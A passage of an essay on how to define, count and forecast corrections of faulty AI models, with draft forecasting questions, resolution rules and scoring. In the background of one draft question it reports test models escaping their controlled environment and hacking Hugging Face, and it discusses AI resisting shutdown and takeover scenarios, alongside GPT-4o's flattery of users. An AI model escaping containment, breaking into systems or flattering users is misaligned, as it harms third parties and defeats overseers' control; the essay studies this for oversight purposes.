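All the corrections so far relied on the developer controlling the computers that ran the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download them and run a copy. OpenAI twice postponed releasing such a model. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* describes the concern that nobody can recall or monitor the model after its release.

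People can still detect a fault in an open-weight model, and the developer can still decide to act. The developer can take down the download page or publish a better version, but neither changes the copies people already have. Checking the fix is also nearly impossible, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

One advantage of open weights is that a user who dislikes a new version can go back to an old one without asking anybody, which ChatGPT users could not do for themselves in April 2025. This helps when the fault hurts the user, but not when the user wants the fault, for instance because the model will help with a crime.

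Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew the flaw was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version then, so users went months without the fix. A correction should be dated from when it reaches users.

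Taking down an open-weight model because of a fault should count as an attempted correction with an incomplete result. Cases where nobody attempts a correction because it would achieve so little are harder to handle. If people moved from hosted models to open-weight ones, the number of failed corrections might not rise, even though far fewer faults could be corrected.

### Counting the cases three ways

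The table below codes each case on the seven differences. It includes the postponed open-weight model for comparison. OpenAI wanted more time for safety tests and had not announced a specific fault, so the delay was a precaution.

| Case | Deployed? | Who forced it | Users affected | Full or partial | How long | Fault stopped? | Harm undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback, April 2025 | Yes | OpenAI | All users of the update | Full | Open-ended | Yes, by OpenAI's account | No |
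| Grok image limits, January 2026 | Yes | xAI | Users on X | Partial | Open-ended | No, it continued in the app | No |
| Fable 5 shut-off, June 2026 | Yes | US government | All | Full | About 19 days | Existence of a serious fault disputed | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation, September 2026 | No | OpenAI | None | Full, but base model kept | Permanent for this version | Never reached the public | Nothing to undo |
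| First training pause, summer 2026 | No | OpenAI | None | Partial | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A similar fault followed | Not reported |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | No | OpenAI | None | Partial | At least six days | Yes, by OpenAI's account | None reported |
| Open-weight model postponed | No | OpenAI | None | Delay only | Not announced | No specific fault | Nothing to undo |

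Under a strict definition, a correction happens only when a developer replaces or withdraws a deployed model for all users because of a fault it admits, and the fault stops. A middle definition includes any reversal, withdrawal or substantial restriction of a deployed model over a publicly described fault, regardless of who forced it or whether it worked. A loose definition also includes cancelled releases and paused training.

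| Case | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok image limits | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 shut-off | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation | No | No | Yes |
| First training pause | No | No | Yes |
| Second training pause | No | No | Yes |
| Open-weight model postponed | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **1** | **3** | **6** |
| **Of which OpenAI** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

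The number of corrections from April 2025 to September 2026 ranges from one under the strict definition to six under the loose one. The definition also changes which company stands out, since OpenAI accounts for a third of the middle count and two thirds of the loose one. Some entries are debatable. For example, the loose total falls to five if both training pauses were responses to one continuing fault. The strict total would fall to zero if that definition also required an outsider to confirm the fix, or required someone to undo the harm.

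A forecaster who used these counts as a base rate would get very different answers depending on the definition. If corrections happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next six months is 1 − *e*^(−*n*/3), where *n* is the number in the past eighteen months. That gives 28% under the strict definition, 63% under the middle one and 86% under the loose one. These figures are unreliable because the cases are well-known ones rather than a complete list, and the two pauses were probably not independent. But two forecasters who agreed about everything that had happened could still differ by almost 60 percentage points.

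A complete list of full rollbacks would take more work than reading the news, because a company could release an update and reverse it without announcing either. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the GPT-4o update and that its release notes had said too little about the changes. To complete the list, someone would have to check release notes and status pages month by month and compare how the models behave.

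### The definition to use

The middle definition is the best of the three for questions about second chances. In full, it could read:

A correction event is a dated case in which a developer or public authority responds to a publicly described fault in a deployed AI model by having the model replaced with an earlier version, ending access to it, or restricting what it can do. The change must apply to all users of the model in at least one product or country.

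Actions on the same fault within 90 days should count as one event, even if they involve several models, so the shut-off of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 counts once. Each event should be recorded as "stopped", "incomplete", "disputed" or "unknown" 90 days after the first action. The record should also include who forced the action, who checked it, and what happened to the people already harmed.

The strict definition would be easier to apply, but it excludes failures and gives only one event in eighteen months, too few to learn much from. The loose definition gives more events, but half of them do not involve a deployed model. The middle definition's weakest entry is Fable 5, because the fault is disputed. A reader who would exclude it for that reason still has two events, one correction that worked and one that left a gap.

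The definition misses quick patches. If the new system prompt had completely fixed GPT-4o on Sunday night, OpenAI would have had no reason to roll the model back, and the best possible outcome for users would not have counted as a correction. Counting every prompt change would be worse, because prompts change often and outsiders can't see most of the changes. The definition also depends on companies describing their reasons honestly. A developer could game the measure in several ways, such as by presenting a withdrawal as a scheduled retirement.

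A list of corrections leaves out faults that nobody acted on. Three corrections are reassuring if there were three serious faults but alarming if there were thirty. A tracker therefore needs a second list that records every serious fault in deployed models, whether or not it was corrected. This list should include faults in open-weight models and faults that a developer knows about but decides not to fix. Cancelled releases and training pauses can go on a third list, since they may indicate how careful companies are before anything needs correcting.

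## Writing the question and its resolution criteria

To turn a definition of a correction into a forecasting question, the writer has to choose the companies, the dates and the source that will settle the answer, and decide what happens if that source goes offline. If something important is missing, the platform may have to annul the question, which means closing it without an answer. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

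### Drafting in order

Many people will read only the headline, so it should describe the same event as the criteria. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* advises keeping the headline short by moving tedious details into the fine print. The background comes next and gives at least 100 words of facts that forecasters would otherwise have to look up. For a question about withdrawn models, the most useful facts are the dates of earlier withdrawals, because they give a base rate.

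The time window needs absolute dates and a time zone, since "within a year of this question opening" may confuse someone who finds the question in 2029. The choice of window can also decide the answer. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), forecasters gave a 2.5% chance that one of these companies would announce a safety pause in all its training runs above a certain size before 2026. OpenAI's first pause came in July 2026, about seven months too late, so someone who answered yes because they foresaw that safety problems would make the company stop training would still have been wrong.

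The threshold should leave real doubt about the answer. The middle definition of a correction event gives about two events a year. At that rate, there is an 86% chance of at least one event in 2027, a 59% chance of at least two, and a 5% chance of at least five. "At least two" is the best of these thresholds, unless optimists and pessimists disagree more about one of the others.

The resolution source might be a company's status page, a government notice or a list of news outlets. The writer has to decide whether the question is about what happens or about what the source reports. "Will Google withdraw the model?" is about what happens, whereas "Will Google announce that it has withdrawn the model?" would resolve "no" if Google withdrew it without telling anyone. Metaculus assumes that the true answer matters unless the author stresses otherwise, according to its *Question Approval Checklist*.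 The answer must also be quick to check. Metaculus normally rejects a question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which rules out "How many AI faults did developers fix?"

The fine print contains the definitions and edge cases. For a question about whether a company will withdraw a model, the edge cases include a model that disappears from the company's app but stays available to programmers, and one that returns a week later under another name.

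Finally, the writer has to plan for the source failing. A forecaster who checked 100 questions by hand for Bosse and colleagues found that three had to be annulled, all because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and the permitted sources did not publish the other two. Organisations also change their names. METR was formerly ARC Evals, so a question from early 2023 about its findings would have needed the words "or its successor". A company might also redefine "incident" on its status page halfway through the year. Before anyone makes a forecast, the writer should decide whether the resolver would then keep to the old definition, turn to a second source or annul the question.

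### How drafts fail

A word is ambiguous if it has two meanings that would lead to different answers. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 after detecting dangerous capabilities. From the headline alone, pausing a model could mean stopping its training or cutting off its users. The ambiguity didn't affect the result, because the question resolved "no" for all three companies. In 2026, though, OpenAI stopped training a model and Anthropic cut off users from one.

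Underspecified criteria are clear about the cases they cover but don't cover something that happens. Suppose a question in April 2025 had been whether OpenAI would roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of releasing it. OpenAI dates the release to 25 April and the start of the rollback to 28 April, three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* puts the rollback four days after the release. Both dates are reasonable, because the rollback took about a day. The criteria would have needed to specify whether the rollback counted once it reached the first user or only once it reached the last.

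A question resolves spuriously when an event fits its wording but has nothing to do with what the writer wanted to know. For example, a question meant to detect resistance might ask whether an AI system will keep running for more than 24 hours after its operator tries to shut it down. A transcription program that freezes over a weekend would also count. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and think better wording would reduce it but not eliminate it.

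A trivial pathway is an easy way for a question to resolve "yes" without the difficult event it was meant to forecast. Manifold's copy of the question about pausing training, *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, counts a pause of any length, so a company could have triggered a "yes" by stopping for an afternoon and citing safety. A question about model withdrawals could resolve "yes" through ordinary retirement, because developers routinely switch off old models and nearly every old model has some known flaw that a press release could mention.

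A question isn't worth forecasting if its threshold makes the answer obvious. OpenAI needed about five days to remove the faulty GPT-4o, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within a day. If a widely used model turns out to be dangerous, its developer will almost certainly take more than a minute but less than a year to withdraw it.

A headline can also suggest a bigger event than the criteria require. The headline of Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* suggests a company stepping back from AI, but a delayed product release is enough for a "yes". OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety arguably qualifies, even though the company went on developing its successors. Someone who saw only the headline would take the 25% forecast as the chance of something much bigger. The criteria also require the company to have a market capitalisation above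 $100 billion or revenue above $50 billion, and people could disagree about the market capitalisation of a private company.

Questions about what executives will say deserve particular suspicion, and it's usually better to ask what companies will do. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?* depends on whether one of the CEOs will "publicly commit to specific limitations", which forecasters thought 10% likely. In its checklist, Metaculus advises against making a question depend on particular words, because public figures under pressure tend to choose vague ones.

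### One claim in three drafts

The claim "Developers will be able to undo a serious mistake" needs rewording because nobody can observe an ability until someone uses it. The first draft of the question therefore replaces the ability with an event and adds a date: "Will an AI developer undo a serious mistake in 2027?" This is still very ambiguous, because a start-up that corrects a wrong price in its chatbot could count, and so could a company that fixes a model but leaves the people the model harmed without help.

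The second draft is "Will Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI roll back or withdraw a deployed model in 2027 because of a fault?" This makes clear who must act and what they must do, but the question can still resolve "yes" too easily. A rollback over badly formatted tables would count, and so would withdrawing a dangerous model after eleven months of complaints.

The third draft requires a dangerous fault and sets a deadline: "Will a major AI developer remove a dangerously faulty model within 14 days in 2027?" It uses "remove" instead of the first draft's "undo" because "undo" would suggest that someone must repair the harm, which the criteria do not require.

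### Three questions for 2027

The full text of the yes-or-no question follows, with dates in the format that Metaculus prefers.

> *Will a major AI developer remove a dangerously faulty model within 14 days in 2027?*
>
> Background: AI developers sometimes release a model, find that it behaves dangerously, and withdraw it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and urged them to act on impulse. It restored the previous version within about five days. In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image features on X after people made sexualised pictures of real people, but a separate app still produced them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users after a US government order. Anthropic disputed the government's concern and restored access from July 1. Some researchers expect developers to keep removing faulty models promptly, while others expect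 that a much more capable model could one day prevent its own removal.
>
> Resolution criteria: This question resolves Yes if, between January 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC and December 31, 2027, 23:59 UTC, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, or ends access to it, because of a dangerous fault. The change must reach all users of every product the developer controls within 14 days of the first public description of the fault. Otherwise it resolves No.
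>
> Fine print: A model is deployed if people outside the company can use it. A dangerous fault is behaviour that the developer did not intend and that risks injury, serious psychological harm, sexual images of real people without their consent, loss of money or data, or unauthorised access to computers. A fault counts even if it has harmed nobody, but not if the developer publicly denies that it was dangerous and has not withdrawn the denial by March 31, 2028. Removals under government orders count, but retirements that the developer scheduled before the fault became public do not. A removal does not count if the developer offers the same version again within 90 days without a change meant to fix the fault.
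>
> Sources: The resolver will use the developer's website, release notes and status page. If these disappear, change or leave the answer unclear, the resolver will use reports from at least two of the Associated Press, the BBC, Bloomberg and Reuters. If credible sources disagree about dates, the resolver will use the earliest date for the first description and the latest for the completion of the removal. A company that takes over a developer's models counts as that developer. If a removal took place but no source shows whether it met the deadline, and no other removal qualifies, the platform will annul the question.

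A "no" could mean either that developers had failed to remove dangerous models or that they had released none. The numerical question has no such deadline, and failed attempts count.

> *How many times will someone reverse, withdraw or restrict a faulty model from a major AI developer in 2027?*
>
> Background: The background to the question above also applies here. By the criteria below, there were three such events between April 2025 and September 2026, though a full search might find more.
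>
> Resolution criteria: This question resolves as the number of correction events that involve models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI and begin between January 1, 2027, 00:00 UTC and December 31, 2027, 23:59 UTC. A correction event is a dated case in which a developer or public authority responds to a publicly described fault in a deployed AI model by having the model replaced with an earlier version, ending access to it, or restricting what it can do. The change must apply to all users of the model in at least one product or country.
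>
> Fine print: Actions on the same fault within 90 days count as one event, even if they involve several models. Incomplete and disputed corrections count. A change to a model's standing instructions does not count by itself.
>
> Sources: Until January 31, 2028, anyone may submit a case with a link to a statement by the developer or a public authority, or to a report by the Associated Press, the BBC, Bloomberg or Reuters. The resolver will consider only these cases. If a link stops working, an archived copy is acceptable.
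>
> Range: 0 to 15 events, with an open upper bound.

Letting forecasters submit cases reduces the resolver's work, and Metaculus allows this if its staff approve each case. The range should be wide enough, since the chance of more than 15 events would be below 1% even if the true rate were eight a year, four times the known rate. A question about the typical delay before a correction would be more informative, but at two events a year there is a 14% chance that none will occur in 2027, which would leave no delay to measure.

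The conditional question is about what happens after something has gone badly wrong.

> *If a severe AI incident occurs in 2027, will the developer contain the model within seven days?*
>
> Background: In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training and strengthened its research systems, but a research model gained limited internet access in September. Researchers disagree about whether developers could contain more capable models after an incident like this. Forecasters should give the probability that the developer contains the model if a severe incident occurs.
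>
> Resolution criteria: A severe incident is one in which an AI model, without instructions to do so, breaks into another organisation's computers, causes at least $10 million of damage, or kills or seriously injures someone by controlling physical equipment. This question is about the first severe incident to begin in 2027 (UTC). It resolves Yes if, within seven days of learning of the incident, the developer stops every running copy of the model or cuts every copy off from outside computers, and nobody confirms another severe incident involving the same model in the next 90 days. Otherwise it resolves No. If no severe incident occurs, the platform will annul the question.
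>
> Fine print: Models under test count. Road vehicles do not count as physical equipment. If anyone can download the model's weights, the question resolves No, because the developer cannot stop every copy.
>
> Sources: The developer, a victim or a public authority must publicly confirm the incident by January 31, 2028. Their statements also settle whether the developer contained the model. If they do not show when the developer learned of the incident, the seven days begin with the first public report. If their statements conflict, the public authority's prevails. The question resolves by May 31, 2028.

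Without the clause about vehicles, a driverless car crash in January could meet the question's condition, and later incidents would not count. Conditional questions also have the drawback of often being annulled. If a severe incident has a 30% chance of happening, there is a 70% chance that forecasters' work will not be scored. Lowering the bar for "severe" would make annulment rarer, but the question would then more often be about incidents that everyone expects a developer to be able to contain.

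### Backtesting the yes-or-no question

Backtesting means applying a draft question to past cases, as if its window had covered them, to see whether it would have resolved as the writer intended. The writer should decide how each case ought to resolve before applying the draft, because it's tempting to change those answers after seeing the results.

| Past case | Intended answer | Answer under the criteria | What decides it |
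|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | Yes | Yes | OpenAI restored an earlier version within 14 days |
| Grok image limits | No | No | xAI restricted features and left the model available |
| Fable 5 shut-off | No, because the fault is disputed | No | Anthropic denied that the finding justified a recall |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation | No | No | OpenAI never deployed the model |
| First OpenAI training pause | No | No | OpenAI did not remove a deployed model |

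If the criteria required proof of injury, the GPT-4o case would not meet them, because OpenAI published no figures on harm. Without the clause about denials, the Fable 5 case would resolve "yes", since Anthropic ended all access on the day of the government's order. Applying that clause here takes some judgement, because it depends on the company's wording. Anthropic called the disclosed findings benign or minor, which is close to denying danger but does not do so explicitly. The fine print should therefore add that calling a fault minor counts as a denial.

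One "yes" in eighteen months implies about a 49% chance of a "yes" in 2027 if the rate is steady, so the threshold leaves the outcome quite uncertain. The disagreement over GPT-4o's dates doesn't matter with a 14-day limit, though it might have with a limit of three or four days.

Five correct answers out of five are only limited evidence that the wording works, because the writer had these cases in mind while drafting. A fairer test would give the wording to someone who didn't help draft it, along with several cases the writer hadn't used. That person should work only from sources that existed soon after each event, since a detailed account that a company published months later may make a question look easier to resolve than it would have been at the time.

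### Tight rules or stated intent

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the market resolved "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it for national security reasons. A question about AI could easily resolve incorrectly for the same reason. The US government's letter about Fable 5 gave no details of its concern, so a question that required the government to name the fault might have resolved "no" however serious the fault was.

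People who favour tight rules would accept the missile result. The market's spokesman argued that traders have to know the rules before they place an order. If an arbiter can overrule the wording, forecasters must predict the arbiter as well as the event. Gil points out that a corrupt arbiter could also bet on the market and then decide it in their own favour. Strangers can share tight rules more easily, too, because they needn't trust one another's judgement.

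The argument for resolving questions by their intent is that people commission forecasts to learn about missiles, not about what press offices announce. Rules also go out of date, and very narrow ones can miss the event. A question about whether Congress will pass a particular bill on AI shutdowns would resolve "no" if Congress put the same text into another bill and passed that. Asking whether Congress will pass a law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models is closer to what matters, but leaves more room for dispute about how the question should resolve.

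Gil sees a trade-off in wording that leaves an arbiter no discretion, because the arbiter then cannot correct for criteria that miss the real concern. If nobody can write criteria that match that concern, some ambiguity and a trusted arbiter may be better. But his other example shows that ambiguity can still leave the arbiter unsure. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They had not settled what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant and needed an arbiter, who was not certain of the decision even after making it.

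A sensible compromise is to state the question's intent in one sentence and use it only where the wording is unclear. Clear wording stands, even if the result is silly. For the yes-or-no question, the sentence could be "The purpose is to learn whether developers can quickly take back a dangerous model." Suppose a company fixes a dangerous model in two days by releasing a newer version. Users are safe and the purpose seems satisfied, but this would not count because the criteria clearly require restoring an earlier version or ending access. People will still sometimes disagree about whether wording is clear. The compromise works best for questions that resolve within a year or so. A question about 2035 should give more weight to intent, because the companies and products in its criteria may no longer exist.

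### Why "unrecoverable" resisted definition

In their study of disagreements about AI risk, Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe to include "unrecoverable collapse" as well as extinction. Such a collapse must start before 2100 and keep annual world output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, or the population below one million, for at least a million continuous years. Nobody could confirm it until those million years had passed. If only 900,000 people were alive in 2100, a resolver at that time could not know whether the population would recover.

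But "unrecoverable" is a prediction, and the million years stand in for "never". Greaves (2023) surveys the alternatives in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One can define a catastrophe after the fact, by what humanity actually lost, or beforehand, by how far its prospects have fallen. Judging beforehand avoids the wait but requires somebody's probability of recovery, and optimists and pessimists would give very different ones. One must also choose between lost expected value and lost potential. A disaster might make a good future very unlikely but still possible, which would greatly lower the expected value but arguably leave some of the potential.

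The Forecasting Research Institute's staff first wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea that humanity's long-term potential could be destroyed. After interviewing experts, they could not find satisfactory criteria for that or for an "unrecoverable dystopia". Advisers who were concerned about AI thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. But if AI systems took power from every government while the economy boomed and most people survived, neither population nor economic output would fall below its threshold. One critic of the study thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. That is closer to the real worry, but a resolver would have to judge something that had not happened.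 The institute concedes that its definition of "AI takeover" may also not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which would be easier to observe and could be settled by 2100. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance and the median sceptic 1%, so the two groups still disagreed widely when the question did not involve recovery.

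The same substitution works for smaller mistakes. If an AI agent corrupts a hospital's records in 2027, a question about whether the hospital restores them within 180 days can be resolved at the deadline. Nobody can establish in 2027 that the records are permanently lost, because a technician might find a backup in 2031.

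## Resolving and scoring the questions

When a question's deadline passes on Metaculus, only the site's administrators can decide what happened. They can also close the question without an answer, by calling it ambiguous or annulling it. A question is ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, for instance because reports conflict about whether a developer ever withdrew a model. Administrators annul a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Forecasters get no score in either case.

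### Who decides

Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade event contracts for real money, settles each contract under rules it files with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Its rival Polymarket leaves disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency, a process that Fortune (2025) calls "murky". These holders don't need to know anything about AI, and they might also have bet on the outcome.

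For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes appoints a resolution council, a person or group that decides the answer. A council can judge things that no document records, such as whether a developer could have withdrawn a model if it had tried. Such judgements bear more directly on correctability than anything that can be confirmed from a press release. But forecasters then also have to predict the council's opinion, so the platform should name the members in advance and bar them from forecasting on the question.

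### The student debt market

In February 2022, Kalshi listed a contract headlined "Will student debt be forgiven?" that paid one dollar for a "yes". Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2022) defined in detail what would count. Forgiveness had to be worth at least $5,000 and open to all federal borrowers, apart from a list of permitted restrictions such as an income limit. The filing gave examples of plans that would and wouldn't qualify, citing bills in Congress by number.

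On 24 August, President Biden announced a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of debt for most borrowers below an income limit, and more for some. The plan resembled those in the examples, but it relied on the Department of Education's existing powers, and the contract paid only if forgiveness came through an executive order or a bill that became law. Kalshi emailed its traders to explain that forgiveness by any other route would not count. The market would stay open until January 2023 and then resolve "no". The company apologised for the confusion, but added that it "always will resolve markets based on its rules".

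Kalshi was probably right to follow the rules, since some traders had read them and bet accordingly. But the price had become useless to anyone who wanted to know whether borrowers would get relief. The contract's drafters had thought hard about who would benefit and by how much, but very little about which kind of document would grant the relief. A contract on model withdrawals could fail in the same way if it required a government order and the developer withdrew the model after a phone call from an official.

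### One AI model, two answers

In March 2026, a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing a powerful model called Claude Mythos, and traders on both platforms bet on when the public would get it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organisations.

Kalshi's rules required a public release of "a model called Mythos". Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, reports that Kalshi's contracts for June, July, August and September deadlines all settled "no". The rules of one Polymarket market, which Orrery's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 9, 2026?* (2026) reproduces, also accepted any model that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class", and that market resolved "yes". Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* (2026) had narrower rules, which required either the Mythos name or confirmation that the released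 model was the leaked one.

According to Octagon AI (2026), Kalshi's price for a release before August fell by 82 percentage points to 7% on launch day. That price was badly misleading as an estimate of the chance that the public would soon have a model of this class, because the public got one that day. Both platforms seem to have applied their rules correctly.

Platforms can also disagree about what happened. In February, Polymarket decided that the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

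### Letting language models write and settle the questions

Human resolvers are slow, so Bosse and colleagues built a system in which language models do nearly all the work. They began with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access turned each one into one to seven rough questions, and other agents added resolution criteria, producing 14,073 questions. More agents rated every question on its quality, its clarity and whether an agent could settle it. The system kept only questions with top marks on all three, and removing duplicates left 1,499.

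All of these questions had deadlines between mid-October and the end of December 2025. In January 2026, three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131, which went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.5.

To measure the errors, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The system had made four mistakes. One "yes" should have been "no", one "no" should have been "yes", and two questions it answered should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 4.9% of the automated resolutions are wrong and that 3.9% of the generated questions need annulment. These estimates are slightly above the raw counts of four and three because the method adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, a common precaution with small samples. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1.6%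 to 9.8% for wrong resolutions and 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions were stricter, and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Those are good results for a system that needs so little human effort, but it would probably do worse on questions about AI faults. None of the 12 question topics was AI. More importantly, about 71% of the answers were "no", which can be hard to establish. If a web search finds no report of a US attack on Greenland, there was no attack, but a sanctions list may have new names that the search missed. The Gemini agents got a question of that kind wrong, and a search could miss a quiet rollback in the same way. On their own, the Gemini agents would also have annulled no questions, including any they could not resolve.

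Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, though no model can look up a rollback that the developer never disclosed. For a handful of questions about correctability, it makes sense to have agents search release notes and status pages for possible cases and a person decide how each question resolves, because one wrong answer matters far more among three questions than among 1,499.

### The Brier score

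The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

The suspension of Fable 5 provides two real forecasts to score. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026) let people bet on when the model would return. On 15 June, according to CryptoSlate's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* (2026), the price implied a 59.5% chance of a return by 22 June and a 78.5% chance by 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the date of the return as 1 July, so the answers were "no" and "yes":

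- By 22 June: (0.595 − 0)² = 0.354
- By 1 July: (0.785 − 1)² = 0.046

The average is 0.200, somewhat better than guessing 50% both times.

Much of a single score is luck. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?* (2026) shows that the contract for a return by 30 June traded at 41% at one point. That forecast scores 0.168. If Anthropic had restored access a day earlier, the same forecast, based on the same reasoning, would have scored 0.348, more than twice as bad. FutureSearch (2026), the company where Bosse and his colleagues work, estimated on 20 June that the model would most likely be back around 2 July. That estimate was impressive, since it missed by only one day, but a much worse forecaster could have come that close once.

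The mathematics shows how many questions it takes to tell skill from luck. If the true chance of a "yes" is *q* and you forecast *p*, your expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Forecasters can't change the first term. The second is smallest when *p* = *q*, so they get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.1², or 0.01. On any one question, they will beat their rival by 0.07 if the answer is "yes" and lose by 0.13 if it is "no", so the worse forecaster comes out ahead 30% of the time. It would take 336 independent questions of this kind, or more than a century at three questions a year, before the expected advantage was twice its standard error.

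Forecasters need a track record on other subjects too, even though skill at predicting elections may not carry over fully to AI. Declaring a winner after one important question would also be a mistake. On the METR question about models evading deactivation, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant 25%. A "no" would give them Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0625, where lower is better. The sceptic would look far better, even though the concerned participant had also expected a "no", giving it a 75% chance.

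### Evidence that the developer holds

The developer of an AI model holds most of the evidence about a fault, including when staff first noticed it and whether the fix worked, and can choose what to publish. Metaculus points out that questions are biased towards "no" when they set a high standard of proof or need a lot of research to show that something happened. This bias can make developers look less able to correct mistakes if they keep successful repairs secret, or more able if they keep failed repairs secret.

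A resolution council could inspect a developer's records in confidence and publish only the answer. But the developer would have to agree, and those with the most to hide would probably refuse. Questions could instead cover only what outsiders can observe, such as how a public model does on the same flattery test each week. That test would have detected the GPT-4o fault and its removal, but it would not detect a model escaping from a test environment inside the company.

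### Insiders who trade, and insiders who decide

Employees, including those at AI companies, can use confidential information to bet on prediction markets. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using unpublished company data on search trends to win more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, Fortune (2026) reports. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to an executive's message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*, describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 from bets placed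 shortly before the release of GPT-5.2, though that alone doesn't prove they belonged to insiders.

Letting insiders trade can make prices more informative. If an engineer knows that a model is dangerous and buys "yes" on its withdrawal, the price rises and others learn that withdrawal is more likely. But the engineer makes more money if the fault stays secret until the purchase is complete, so trading rewards them for delaying a warning they should give. Outsiders who keep losing to insiders will also stop trading.

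An insider who can cause the outcome is a worse problem than one who only knows it. *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* recounts one such case. Suppose a market asks whether a developer will remove a faulty model within 14 days. An engineer who has bet on "no" could win by delaying the last step of the rollback one afternoon past the deadline, and the market would then have made the mistake harder to correct.

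Platforms can limit the damage by capping bets, as Kalshi did at $25,000 per trader for the student debt contract. According to *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026), a report by Taiwan's 商傳媒, Kalshi now also asks traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work, and is setting up a channel for whistleblowers. These measures don't stop an employee from tipping off a friend. Questions about live safety decisions are probably better run without money. Metaculus scores would still give an insider some reason to cheat, but few people would delay a rollback to improve their score.

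### Waiting nine years for a dollar

Long waits distort prices even when everyone is honest. At 5% annual interest, $1 paid in nine years is worth 1 / 1.05⁹, or about 64 cents, today. Suppose a contract pays $1 if developers can still withdraw faulty models in nine years, and all the traders agree that the chance is 90%. To them, a "yes" contract is worth 0.90 × 0.64, or about 58 cents. A "no" contract is worth about 6 cents, so nobody will buy one until the price of "yes" reaches 94 cents. Between 58 and 94 cents, nobody gains by trading, so the price can stay at 65 cents for years even though every trader thinks the chance is 90%.

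The problem is even worse for unlikely events. For something with a 1% chance, the same calculation allows any price from under one cent to 36 cents. A trader can sell early if others change their minds, but they may not. Actual market prices show some sign of the problem. The data company Dune found that Kalshi and Polymarket prices stayed within two percentage points of each other for 97% of trading minutes in live World Cup betting, but that their longer-term prices consistently diverged.

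Paying interest on staked money would remove most of the distortion, but traders would still have to trust the platform to exist and pay out in nine years.

### Bets that nobody can collect

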